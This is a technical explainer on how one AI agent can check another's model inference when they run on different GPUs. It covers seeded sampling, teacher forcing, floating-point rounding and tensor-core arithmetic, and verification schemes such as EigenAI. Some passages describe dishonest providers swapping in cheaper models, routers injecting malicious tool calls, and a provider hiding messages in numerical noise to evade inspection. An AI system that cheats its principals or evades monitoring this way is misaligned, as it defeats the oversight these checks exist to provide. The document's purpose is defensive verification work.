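# Homogeneous-hardware assumptions in multi-agent AI: checking outputs across different machines

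## What does it mean for one agent to check another's computation?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan, call tools and act on the results. Agents now hand work to other agents, usually without being able to see the machine that does it. The first agent can check the computation by re-running part of it and comparing the result with what the second agent returned. This is fairly simple when both use identical machines, but different machines can compute slightly different numbers from the same model and input, so the comparison may fail even if the second agent ran the computation as asked.

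Suppose agent A handles customer refunds and pays agent B to run a specific large model on each case. B returns a sensible paragraph that ends with a recommendation. A much smaller model could have written that paragraph for a fraction of the cost, and A can't tell from the text which model wrote it.

Something close to this already happens in the market for resold model access. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited 24 endpoints (addresses that accept requests for one advertised model) at three unofficial resellers. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, a method for inferring the likely model from its answers to a set of probing questions. One reseller charged the official price for GPT-5, but its answers matched GLM-4-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters. A fingerprint match is only probabilistic evidence, but the quality of the answers would have been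 a worse guide. Qwen2.5-7B, the apparent stand-in for GPT-4o-mini at another reseller, scored 42.93% on the science questions of the GPQA benchmark, against 44.61% for the real model. The gap was large only on competition mathematics, at 3.33% against 14.44%.

A can do better than guess if it has a copy of the model. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) calls the party that runs the model the provider and the party that checks it the verifier. A specification records the model weights, numerical precision, sampling settings and random seed that the provider promised to use. The verifier checks whether the output fits this specification. Because the verifier needs the weights, the method suits open models or a company checking its own servers, but an ordinary customer of GPT-5 could not use it.

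### From prompt to text

Running a trained model on an input is called inference. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example that fits agent A's business. The text so far is "refund order please", and the vocabulary has only four tokens, each naming an action. The logits are 2.5 for `lookup_order`, 1.35 for `escalate_case`, 1.0 for `ask_clarify` and −1.0 for `deny_request`.

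Greedy decoding takes the highest logit, so the next token is `lookup_order`, and chance plays no part. Sampling first turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), summed over all tokens j

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature. Raising T flattens the distribution, and lowering it sharpens the distribution. At T = 1 the four probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. At T = 0.5 the first rises to 0.869.

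The program now selects a token by drawing a number between 0 and 1. A draw between 0 and 0.637 selects the first token, and a draw between 0.637 and 0.839 selects the second, so a draw of 0.70 gives `escalate_case`. A pseudo-random number generator computes the draw deterministically from a starting value, called the seed, so a verifier with the same logits, seed and generator also draws 0.70 and selects `escalate_case`.

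Many inference engines choose each token with the Gumbel-max trick. They add seeded noise, scaled by the temperature, to every logit and pick the token with the largest total. Karvonen and colleagues found that when the provider and verifier used this method with the same seed, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Where they differed, there were typically only two or three candidate tokens.

It matters who picks the seed. If B could choose it afterwards, B could try a thousand seeds and hand over whichever answer it liked best, and every one of them would pass. A should therefore fix the seed beforehand. The two sides also have to agree on the generator, because a processor, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU each produce a different sequence from the same seed, as Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe in *OPEN-1B*. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip that runs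 most large models.)

### Why checking can cost less than generating

B had to produce its answer one token at a time, in a phase called decode, because the model computes each new token from the ones before it. Reading a prompt is faster because all its tokens are there from the start, so the model can process them in a single parallel pass, called prefill. A verifier who has B's finished answer can treat it as a prompt and, in one pass, compute the logits at every position from the tokens before it.

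Prefill typically has 3 to 10 times the throughput of decode, according to Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. Decode spends much of its time fetching stored results for earlier tokens from memory, while prefill keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy.

Feeding the model a given answer in place of its own is called teacher forcing. It saves time and keeps a disagreement at one token from affecting the comparison of later tokens. At each position, the verifier continues from B's previous tokens, picks the next token using the agreed seed, and records whether B's token matches. If the verifier instead wrote its own answer from scratch and differed from B at token 40, every later token would follow from a different text, and A would learn very little from comparing the rest.

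The fast pass can differ from B's slow one in the last digits even when both sides use the same type of chip. *Vosti* (2026) explains that the order in which a GPU program adds numbers depends partly on the shape of the data. That shape differs between the two passes because the fast one processes the whole text at once and B's processes one token at a time.

### Determinism and bitwise reproducibility

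The check works best when the verifier computes the same logits from the same input. People often confuse two properties that affect this. Donaghy and colleagues define determinism as getting the same result every time on the same machine in the same environment. Bitwise reproducibility is stronger, because it requires the result to be identical to the last bit on different kinds of machine.

A machine can easily reproduce its own results without matching those of a different machine. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that repeated runs gave identical bits when the GPU model, the software, the number format and the way several GPUs shared the work stayed the same, except for some models stored in integer formats.

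*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) compared three Nvidia GPUs, the A100, the L40S and the H100, changing only the GPU. All three ran an earlier method that uses 32-bit arithmetic to keep differences small. They still computed different logits because the software adds the same numbers in a different order on each GPU. The tokens matched most of the time, since the differences were usually too small to change which token had the highest logit.

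So if B honestly ran the model on an H100 and A requires identical logits from an A100, A will reject good work, which is a false alarm. Rerunning the model on B's machine would not reveal the problem, since the H100 may produce the same logits every time.

### What a dishonest provider might do

The framework in *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2025) requires identical machines. The paper considers two kinds of cheating. To save money, B may run a cheaper model and sell its text as the expensive model's. B may also insert a harmful or unverified passage into an otherwise genuine answer.

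An agent can cheat to save money by sending all or only some of its requests to a cheaper model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) calls the first "substitution" and the second "dilution". Dilution is harder to detect for a verifier who checks only a sample of answers. If B swaps the model on 30% of requests, a single random check has a 70% chance of landing on an honest answer. The probability that ten independent checks all miss is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3%, assuming each check always recognises the cheaper model's text.

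Some middlemen also plant content. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu et al., 2026) studied commodity routers, which are services that pass requests between customers and model providers. Nine of the 428 routers measured injected malicious tool calls, according to the summary in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026). A tool call is text that makes an agent act, such as by running a program or sending a payment, so a small change to one can do a lot of damage.

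The two kinds of cheating produce different patterns of mismatches. If B substitutes a model that needs less compute, its tokens will tend to disagree with the verifier's throughout the text. If B plants a passage, it may change only one digit in an account number and then let the real model continue from the altered text. Under teacher forcing, that digit may be the only mismatch it causes. Honest numerical noise also produces isolated mismatches. At a match rate of 98%, an 800-token answer would contain 16 of them, so a verifier that only counts mismatches cannot pick out the planted digit. It would also have to check how far B's token scored below the one it expected, since noise tends to swap tokens that were nearly tied.

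### What a passed check shows

When the comparison succeeds, A learns that the named model produces this text from the agreed input and settings. A does not learn whether B ran the model for this request, because B could have reused an answer saved from an earlier customer who sent the same prompt and seed. A has little reason to object to such reuse.

The comparison has to cover the choice of tokens. Some methods compare only the model's internal values, which B sends along with the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that B could defeat these methods by writing whatever text it likes, running the real model over it once, and sending the values from that pass. Those values show that the model processed the text, but not that it generated the text. A shared seed mostly solves this problem, because the verifier can then work out which token the sampler should have picked.

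An output can pass the check and still be false, because the right model can produce a false statement even when B runs it faithfully. Chong and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their own method, which records where an answer came from but does not remove hallucinations (fluent but false statements). B can also pass the check while intending to mislead A, for example by including a misleading document in a prompt that A accepts.

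A failed check does not prove bad intent, because an honest provider's software can have bugs. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's service that for weeks kept it from picking the most likely tokens and put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. A verifier comparing tokens would have had good reason to flag those outputs.

### Four levels of agreement

A must decide how closely two runs have to agree before it accepts the answer. Hydari and Iqbal distinguish variation in the computation, the text, the agent's action and the business result, and a verifier can compare runs at any of these four levels. In the table, each example below the first row agrees at its own level and differs at the level above it.

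| Level | What the verifier compares | Two runs of the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Same bits | Every logit, to the last binary digit | Both machines compute exactly 2.5 for `lookup_order` |
| Same tokens | The text | One computes 2.5 and the other 2.5001; both write `lookup_order` |
| Same decision | The action that the agent's software reads from the text | The wording differs; both look up the same order |
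| Same outcome | The result for the customer | One looks up the order, the other asks a question first; both end in the same refund |

Agreement in one row tends to carry over to the row below, but only under certain conditions. Identical logits give identical tokens if both sides decode greedily and break ties by the same rule. *BlockLock* (2026) uses this step in a proof by induction, in which adding the same token to the same text leads to the same logits at the next step. With sampling, both sides also need the same seed and random number generator. Identical text leads to the same decision if the same software reads it, although a timeout or a changed validation rule can still lead one run to a different decision.

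Outcomes depend on the world outside the model. Two runs may make the same lookup and get different replies because someone updated the order database in between. Reusing the seed doesn't reproduce the earlier replies, so a verifier who wants to replay a whole task needs a record of what B's tools returned at the time.

The looser levels allow for honest differences between machines, but A learns less from them. A small model will often choose `lookup_order` too, so if A compares only decisions, a cheaper model substituted for the agreed one passes whenever it picks the same tool. That may be all A needs when it cares only about the action, but A still does not know whether it got the model it paid for.

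## Why do the simplest checks require identical machines?

The simplest check compares two texts token by token and treats any difference as a failure. Chong and colleagues built their framework on this rule. Nobody has to decide how large a difference is acceptable, but the check works only if an honest verifier always reproduces the provider's tokens.

### Regenerating part of an answer

Suppose B answers A's prompt with 792 tokens, and A wants to check tokens 401 to 450. A gives its own copy of the model the prompt and B's first 400 tokens, generates the next 50 with the same seed and settings, and compares them with B's. On identical machines the two passages should match, so a mismatch means that B did not run the computation it promised.

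Chong and colleagues timed this check with Llama 3, an open model from Meta, on one Nvidia RTX 4000 Ada GPU. The prompt was a two-part financial reasoning problem, and the full 792-token answer took 32.13 seconds.

| Tokens regenerated | Time (seconds) | Full generation time divided by checking time |
|---|---|---|
| Last 50 | 2.59 | 12.4 |
| Last 100 | 5.25 | 6.1 |
| Last 200 | 10.01 | 3.2 |
| Last 400 | 19.85 | 1.6 |

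Checking saves time only because A regenerates just part of the answer. Regenerating took about 0.05 seconds per token, against 0.04 in the original run, so checking all 792 tokens would take A at least as long as B took to generate them. The ratio of 12 is much smaller than in Bitcoin, which inspired Chong and colleagues. A Bitcoin miner computes trillions of hashes to solve a puzzle, and anyone can confirm the solution with one.

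### Sharing the work among several verifiers

Checking 50 tokens reveals nothing about the other 742, and a planted account number could be anywhere among them. Chong and colleagues therefore divide the answer into k equal segments and have q verifiers each pick r different segments at random. Let f be the number of segments B tampered with.

Write C(n, r) for the number of ways to choose r items from n. One verifier can choose its segments in C(k, r) ways. It misses the tampering if all of them come from the k − f honest segments, which can happen in C(k − f, r) ways, so it misses with probability C(k − f, r) / C(k, r). Because the verifiers choose independently, the probability that all q of them miss is this fraction raised to the power q. The probability that at least one catches B is therefore:

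P(detect) = 1 − [C(k − f, r) / C(k, r)]^q

If an answer has 20 segments, 2 of them tampered with, a verifier that checks one segment misses the tampering with probability 18/20, or 0.9. Ten such verifiers all miss it with probability 0.9 to the tenth power, about 0.35, so the group detects it about 65% of the time. If each verifier checks two segments, its probability of missing the tampering falls to 153/190, or about 0.805, and the group's detection rate rises to 88.5%.

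Detection is less likely if B tampers with only one segment. The same ten verifiers then catch the tampering 40% of the time with one check each and 65% with two. Reaching 99% with one check each would take 90 verifiers. A provider who runs a cheaper model for the entire answer is much easier to catch, because every segment a verifier might check comes from that model.

Choosing segments at random wastes some work. Ten verifiers checking two segments each regenerate as many tokens as the whole answer contains, but they miss B more than one time in ten because some of them pick the same segments. One verifier could regenerate the entire answer with about the same total computation and find any change. Splitting the work still makes sense if no verifier can spare that much time, since each of the ten would need only about four seconds, or if the group doesn't trust any single member to do the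 whole check.

Chong and colleagues also simulated the sampling, with 10,000 trials per setting, and the results closely matched the formula. The simulation only drew segments at random, so it confirms the counting but doesn't test how well a verifier recognises tampered text. The formula assumes that tampered segments always fail the check and honest ones always pass.

The second assumption fails when machines differ. At the 98% token match rate mentioned earlier, a 40-token segment would match completely only about 45% of the time, if mismatches were independent. Chong and colleagues let any verifier's mismatch start the process of rejecting an answer, so adding verifiers would make the group more likely to reject honest work.

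### When an A40 checked an RTX 4000 Ada

Chong and colleagues then generated an answer on the RTX 4000 Ada and tried to verify it on an A40, another Nvidia GPU. The verification failed even though nobody had cheated. They attribute the failure to small differences in how the two chips compute, which the next section explains.

They call these tests preliminary and give neither the number of prompts nor the share of tokens that differed. The result shows that exact comparison can fail between two GPU models, but not how often.

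They suggest keeping everyone on identical machines by using a specific cloud GPU instance or a version-controlled container, which packages a program with the libraries it needs. A container alone would not have prevented the A40 failure, because it standardizes the software but not the chip.

### How identical is identical enough?

The paper assumes that the check succeeds between identical machines but reports no measurement of this. *Vosti* contains a test very close to such a measurement. On a single Nvidia H200, Llama 3.1 8B generated a response using vLLM, a widely used inference engine. A separate copy of the engine then read the prompt plus longer and longer pieces of that response, much as a verifier would, and the researchers compared the two sets of logits at each position. Only 53 of 384 pairs were identical to the last bit.

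All 384 pairs matched with vLLM's batch-invariant mode on, which is meant to keep a request's result from depending on how many other requests the server processes with it. With a different model, Gemma 3 4B, only 5 of 384 pairs matched under the same mode and settings. Many of the tokens may still have agreed, but a verifier that required identical logits would have rejected nearly all of the pairs.

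The text itself can vary too. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which is mainly about cryptographic proofs of inference, ran the same input repeatedly on one fixed GPU configuration. The tokens matched those from the first run in 16 of 20 cases. The paper attributes the four mismatches to the order of operations on the GPU, but does not identify which part of the software was responsible.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* had more success reproducing results exactly. A verifier needs the same GPU model, software, number format and division of work among GPUs, as well as the exact weights and the batch size (the number of requests the GPU processed together) at each step.

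The individual card doesn't matter, since A100s rented from two different cloud companies gave identical bits. Most of the other conditions stay fixed while a service is running, but the batch size changes with traffic. The provider therefore has to record the batch size at every step or use software whose results don't depend on it.

The verifier may also have to process the text the same way the provider did. In the H200 test, reading the text in one pass often gave different bits from generating it token by token.

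### EigenAI

Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, describe a service designed to keep all these conditions fixed. The service comes from Eigen Labs, which builds on the Ethereum blockchain. EigenCloud announces in *Deterministic Inference Is Here* that the service is running on its main network, and lists two open models for it, gpt-oss-120b and qwen3-32b.

A client's request specifies the container, GPU architecture, driver version, decoding rule and random seed. The provider runs the model under those conditions and publishes an encrypted copy of the request and answer. It also signs a receipt containing a hash of each, which is a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of the data changes.

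Everyone accepts the answer by default, but for a limited time anyone can challenge it. If someone does, a committee of verifiers reruns the request inside trusted execution environments, which are protected areas that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. This keeps the client's prompt private. Each verifier votes on whether its answer matches the provider's byte for byte. If at least two thirds vote that it does, the answer stands. Otherwise the provider loses its deposit, and the answer that most of the committee computed replaces the provider's.

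The deposit is supposed to make cheating a bad bet. If a provider gains G by cheating, loses a deposit S when caught, and faces a challenge with probability π, its expected gain is:

(1 − π)G − πS

This is negative when π is greater than G / (G + S). A provider that could gain $100 from a false answer and has $9,900 at stake would expect to lose money if the chance of a challenge were above 1%. The calculation assumes that a challenge always exposes a false answer. The scheme also has to avoid penalizing honest providers, who would lose their deposits because of numerical noise between machines.

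To avoid such noise, EigenAI requires providers and verifiers to use the same GPU model. It also fixes the versions of the driver and of CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs. Its software builds on llama.cpp, an open-source inference engine, and uses custom kernels, the programs that perform single operations such as a matrix multiplication on the GPU. These kernels always add numbers in the same order.

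Alves and colleagues tested this on two H100 machines with 1,000 prompts covering summarisation, reasoning and code. They hashed the prompt, logits and tokens of each run, and all the hashes matched across 10,000 runs. The hashes still matched when they changed the batch size by up to 20% or ran other work on the same GPU.

None of the hashes from an A100 matched those from an H100, though much of the text was probably the same. The hash includes the logits, which differed by only about one part in ten million, and a single changed bit is enough to alter the hash.

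The reported slowdown is small. Complete inference took about 1.8% longer, and the custom matrix multiplications were 2.4% to 4.1% slower than Nvidia's. The developers measured their own product, so independent tests would be useful. Other attempts at reproducible inference have had larger slowdowns. The engine in *Vosti* was slower than the default modes of both production engines in its comparison, and *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* puts the throughput loss from one earlier set of batch-invariant kernels at about 20%.

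Some results in the tests also varied because of faulty memory, so Alves and colleagues required error-correcting memory, which repairs flipped bits. Such a fault might go unnoticed in an ordinary chatbot service, but here it could cause an honest provider to lose its deposit.

### What a group gains from identical machines

With identical machines, the verifier doesn't have to decide how much difference to allow. It reruns the model once and checks whether the logits or tokens are equal. Karvonen and colleagues, whose own method is designed for varied hardware, agree that verification is simple in this setting.

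A check that allows for honest differences also gives a dishonest provider some room to hide things. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* considers rival countries that have agreed to limit AI development and want to check each other's data centres. A provider there might hide a message in small variations in the output, or add unreported requests to a batch and blame the changed numbers on rounding. If every bit has to match, the provider can't use that excuse, and the verifier can detect any change to the software or batch that affects the rounding. A change that leaves every bit the same will still pass.

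Exact agreement saves storage as well. The provider can keep just a hash of one internal result from near the end of the computation, and the verifier can recompute that hash to check everything that led up to the result. Hashes are useless for approximate comparisons, because two almost identical results have completely different hashes.

The lack of false alarms matters most when cheating is rare. The same paper calculates that 3,200 random checks have about a 96% chance of catching a provider who misreports 0.1% of its records. On average, about three of those checks would land on a false record. If honest records also failed 0.1% of the time, there would be about three false alarms too, so about half of the failed checks would come from honest records.

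### What identical machines cost

The most obvious drawback of requiring identical machines is that it excludes many participants. The owner of an A100 cannot check an EigenAI provider that uses an H100, even with the right model and plenty of spare capacity. Alves and colleagues plan to maintain a separate pool of verifiers for each GPU architecture, which would let more owners join but leave fewer verifiers able to check any given answer. The requirement hardly matters to a company checking its own servers, since it can choose what to buy, but it seriously limits agents that hire strangers, because they would have to turn away honest providers with the wrong GPU.

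The group also becomes dependent on one supplier. All the matching results above come from Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia guarantees identical bits from cuBLAS, its matrix library, only within one version of the toolkit, on GPUs with the same architecture and the same number of processing units, according to documentation quoted by a user in the forum thread *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*. Nvidia separately warns that different architectures may give different bits. cuBLAS is closed-source, so outsiders can't easily find out why a result changed. EigenAI still uses it for some operations, though its developers plan to replace it.

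Upgrades are awkward because everyone has to make them together. PyTorch, a common framework for running models, does not guarantee the same results across releases (PyTorch, *Reproducibility*, 2026). In tests on A100s, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* found identical results with CUDA 12.8 and 12.9, but the model's internal values differed by 1% to 5% between 11.8 and 12.1. A group would need to test each update and then agree when to switch. Verifiers would also have to keep the old version until nobody could challenge an answer produced with it.

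Identical machines can also make identical mistakes. *Vosti* notes that a perfectly deterministic inference system can still compute the wrong logits. Nvidia's *CUDA Toolkit Release Notes* describe such a bug in cuBLAS 12.2. Some operations on Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, should have added a different list of numbers to each matrix in a batch, but added the first list to all of them. If a model used one of these operations, a provider and verifier that both had that version would make the same error, and the check would pass. Similarly, a verifier using the same faulty software could have reproduced the bug that put Thai and Chinese characters into Anthropic's answers, and approved the output.

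Such bugs are still turning up. Nvidia's *CUDA Toolkit 13.2 Update 2* fixed a compiler fault, present since version 12.8, that could corrupt intermediate values in a computation. Nvidia's *cuBLAS Patches* include a later fix for incorrect matrix results on Hopper GPUs. Not every such fault affects language models, and some may produce errors that vary from run to run, which an exact check could catch. But if a bug gives the same wrong answer every time, a group that requires a single software version will keep approving that answer until everyone upgrades, and will reject the correct result from any provider who installs the fix early.

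## Why does the same model compute different numbers on different machines?

Machines that faithfully run the same model get different results mainly because of rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so it has to round as it adds, and the rounding depends on which numbers it adds first.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Many language models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. That is enough for every whole number up to 256. Between 256 and 512 the last of the eight digits stands for 2, so the format can store only even numbers.

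Suppose a machine adds 256 + 1. The exact answer, 257, lies halfway between 256 and 258. The usual rule for ties picks the neighbour whose last binary digit is 0, which here is 256. Adding another 1 gives 256 again. If the machine adds the two 1s first, it gets 2, and 256 + 2 is exactly 258:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 258

Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition, which computers use for numbers of widely varying size, is not associative, so grouping the same numbers differently can change their sum. Using more digits makes the differences smaller but does not remove them. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, demonstrates the effect by adding four numbers and their negatives in 10,000 random orders. The exact sum is zero, but the additions gave 102 different totals, all within about 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

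GPUs usually keep the running total of a long sum in 32 bits, which gives 24 significant binary digits. At that precision, adding 1 to 16,777,216 leaves it unchanged, whereas in bfloat16 the same happens at 256. The GPU typically rounds the finished total to bfloat16 before the next step. This removes most small differences, but two totals on either side of a rounding boundary become neighbouring bfloat16 values, which are 0.4% to 0.8% apart.

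*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) names four operations in which a language model adds long sums. In a matrix multiplication, every output number is a sum of inputs times weights, often thousands of them. Attention combines information from all the earlier tokens, so its sums get longer as the text does. Normalisation adds up the squares of a token's internal values to rescale them. When several GPUs share a layer, they add their partial results together. The model repeats these operations in every layer, so a difference in an early layer feeds into the sums of all the later ones.

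### GPUs are not random

The unpredictable order in which a GPU's many cores finish is usually not why a model's answers vary, though people often give that explanation. The order matters for one operation, atomic addition, in which each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it is ready. Thinking Machines points out that a model's forward pass, the computation that turns a text into logits, normally contains no atomic additions. Most kernels compute each sum on one core or combine the partial sums in a fixed order, so a GPU that multiplies the same two matrices a thousand times gives the same bits every time.

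In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Naci Cankaya traced the exception mentioned earlier, in which some models stored in integer formats varied between runs, to the kernel that converts the stored integers back into ordinary weights. Qwen 3 8B in the GPTQ format gave identical bits with one such kernel, Marlin, but varied with another, ExLlama, which uses atomic additions. An operator can therefore remove this randomness by choosing a different kernel.

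Thinking Machines also tested a full inference engine. They gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Starting at the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

The answers varied because the batch size changed with traffic. If the same requests arrived in the same batches again, the server would repeat every answer exactly. Customers can't see the other requests, so the variation looks random to them. Thinking Machines notes that services running on ordinary processors or on Google's AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), have the same problem.

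### How the batch size changes a sum

A GPU divides the output of a matrix multiplication into tiles and gives each tile to one of its processing units. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers, cut into tiles of 128 by 128, makes 64 tiles. One version of the H100 has 132 processing units, so more than half would be idle.

The library can use the idle units by splitting each sum in two, a method called split-K. One unit adds the first half of the products, another adds the second half, and the GPU then adds the two results. A larger batch has more rows and therefore more tiles, so the library may leave the sums whole. The GPU may therefore group the same request's products differently when the batch size changes, as in the example with 256.

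In Cankaya's tests, the text of the other requests in the batch never affected the result, but their number often did. Neighbouring batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, occasionally gave identical bits because the software performed the operations in the same order for both. When the model was reading text rather than generating it, batch size had no effect above about 4,000 tokens. A verifier comparing two reading passes over a long text may therefore not need to match their batch sizes, though this depends on the kernels.

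To make results independent of batch size, a property called batch invariance, Thinking Machines used one kernel configuration for matrix multiplications of every size, even when a small batch left units idle. They also kept each normalisation sum within one core.

Attention was harder to make batch-invariant, because a long text may need several cores even when there is only one request. An engine might divide 1,000 stored tokens into four parts of 250 on a quiet server and use a different number of parts on a busy one. The batch-invariant version fixes the length of each part and leaves the remainder in the last, so 1,000 tokens might always become three parts of 256 and one of 232. With all these changes, the 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

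The new kernels were about 20% slower than Nvidia's cuBLAS on matrix multiplication, which is the source of the 20% figure in the previous section. The whole server slowed down more. Generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each with Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel. Thinking Machines had not tried very hard to optimise the kernels.

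Gond and colleagues measured a bigger loss from the same matrix kernels. On an H100, these kernels ran 63% slower than cuBLAS when each was at its fastest. SGLang, another widely used inference engine, lost 24% to 36% of its throughput in its own deterministic mode.

Some of this slowdown probably comes from unpolished code rather than the fixed order itself. In *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order as cuBLAS. On larger multiplications, these ran at 56% to 93% of cuBLAS's speed. Kernels in the same language that were free to use any order ran at 61% to 88%, which is hardly better. The comparison slightly favors fixed orders, though, because cuBLAS uses an order selected for speed and changes it with the batch size.

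### What the chip fixes

Batch invariance stops one machine's results from changing with traffic. Two different chips may still produce different results, because part of the arithmetic is built into the hardware.

Modern GPUs have special units for multiplying small blocks of matrices, called tensor cores on Nvidia GPUs and matrix cores on AMD GPUs. A single instruction multiplies many pairs of numbers and adds the products to a running total. IEEE 754, the main standard for floating-point arithmetic, lets manufacturers decide how to carry out sums of many numbers, according to *Generalized Methodology for Determining Numerical Features of Hardware Floating-Point Matrix Multipliers* (2025).

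The manufacturers do not publish the details, so Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MMA-Sim*, worked them out by experiment for ten GPU architectures. They gave each instruction a huge number, its negative and many copies of a tiny number. A tiny number is lost if the unit adds it while the huge number is still in the total, but it is kept if the two huge numbers have already cancelled. They reconstructed the order of addition by moving the huge numbers around and counting how many tiny numbers remained in the total. They then wrote a software model of each instruction and compared it with the chip on more than a million random inputs. The outputs matched bit for bit, except for some of the codes that mark invalid results.

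With 16-bit inputs and a 32-bit total, an Nvidia tensor core works as follows:

1. It multiplies each pair of inputs exactly.
2. It finds the largest exponent (power of two) among the products and the running total.
3. It shifts the other numbers to line up with that exponent, keeps a fixed number of binary digits after the point, and cuts off the rest.
4. It adds the shifted numbers exactly.
5. It cuts the result down to 32 bits.

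Within one such group, the order of addition doesn't affect the result, because the fourth step is exact. But the result depends on the size of the group and on how many binary digits the third step keeps. The A100 keeps 24 digits after the point and the H100 keeps 25. If three products in a group are 1, −1 and 2⁻²⁵, and the rest are zero, the H100 gives the correct answer of 2⁻²⁵. The A100 cuts off the small number before the other two cancel, and gives 0.

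The group size differs too. An H100 can add 16 products to the total in one step. An A100 adds eight, rounds, and then adds the next eight. AMD's chips work differently again:

| GPU | Most 16-bit products added in one step | Digits kept after the point | How it rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | 4 | 23 | Cuts off extra digits |
| Nvidia A100 | 8 | 24 | Cuts off extra digits |
| Nvidia H100 | 16 | 25 | Cuts off extra digits |
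| AMD MI250X | 2, in groups of four | Ordinary 32-bit additions | To the nearest value after each addition |
| AMD MI300X | 8 | 24 for the products | Cuts off digits of the products, rounds down when adding the total, then rounds the result to the nearest value |

Rounding down moves both positive and negative numbers towards minus infinity, whereas cutting off digits moves them towards zero. Errors in the MI300X can therefore build up in one direction, and Xie and colleagues warn that this can noticeably bias results under some conditions. They found that AMD had changed the rounding in the chip's 8-bit instructions, which reduces the problem.

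Chips also handle very small numbers differently. The MI250X replaces subnormal numbers, which are too close to zero for a format's normal encoding, with zero, while the MI300X and Nvidia's tensor cores keep them. AMD's first CDNA generation used another design, which *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) models as adding everything exactly and rounding once at the end. A verifier that tried to predict every bit would therefore need separate rules for each of these three generations of AMD's data-centre chips.

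The differences can be much larger in 8-bit formats, which companies use to make models cheaper to run. In 8-bit tensor-core instructions, Hopper GPUs such as the H100 keep only 13 binary digits after the point, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation keeps 25. If a group switches to 8-bit models, results from its Hopper and Blackwell machines may match less closely than before.

These differences between chips are avoidable. For 64-bit numbers, *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) describes Nvidia's units as doing one standard multiply-and-add after another, and Xie and colleagues found the same procedure in AMD's. But language models rarely use 64-bit arithmetic because it is much slower on these chips.

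Xie and colleagues did not test TPUs. *Mass Matrix Assembly on Tensor Cores for Implicit Particle-In-Cell Methods* (2026) notes that TPUs perform the same basic multiply-and-add operation on blocks of numbers as Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips, but that block sizes and number formats vary. Those differences would be enough to change how a long sum is grouped. To predict every bit of a TPU's answer, a verifier would also need to know how the TPU rounds.

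Some operations give different results on different chips even when they involve no summation. Attention needs exponentials and normalisation needs square roots, which Nvidia GPUs approximate with lookup tables built into the chip. The tables depend on the architecture. While building a software emulator of several GPUs, Cankaya found that the approximations were always repeatable on a given chip but could be wrong by up to two units in the last binary place. IEEE 754 does not fix the results of functions such as exponentials, so two chips can give different values for the same input.

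### What the software decides

A tensor core instruction handles only a few products at a time, so software has to arrange thousands of instructions to complete a long sum. On Nvidia GPUs, the cuBLAS library often does this. It chooses a kernel based on the GPU's architecture and the size of the matrices, but doesn't show users the full order of addition.

Yang and colleagues found the order of addition with a test similar to the one for tensor cores. In one case, where each sum had 576 products, they put a tiny number at the beginning, the pair 1,024 and −1,024 further along, and zeros everywhere else. The tiny number disappeared whenever it was in the same partial sum as the large ones. It first remained in the result when the pair reached position 192, counting from zero, so the first part of the sum had to be 192 products long. Moving the pair further showed that cuBLAS had split the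 sum into three equal parts.

They repeated this kind of analysis until they could predict the order for any matrix size on the H100 and two Blackwell systems. On one of the Blackwell systems, their own kernels matched cuBLAS to the last bit on all but 60 of 110,813 random matrix sizes. The exceptions came from a cuBLAS bug that left out the end of some very long sums.

Their analysis also separates settings that change the bits from settings that affect only speed. Changing the tile size, often suspected as a cause, does not by itself change the result of a tensor-core matrix multiplication, because each output still adds the same products in the same order. Tile size matters if the new size makes the library split the sum or use a different instruction. In normalisation, by contrast, the way the GPU distributes numbers among its threads directly changes the order in which it adds them.

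Yang and colleagues expect two machines that follow the same recorded order to produce the same bits. But they treat the sum inside each instruction as exact, and the only Nvidia GPUs they tested were Hopper and Blackwell models. The A100's tensor cores keep one digit fewer than the H100's, so copying the order to an A100 would probably not be enough to reproduce the H100's bits.

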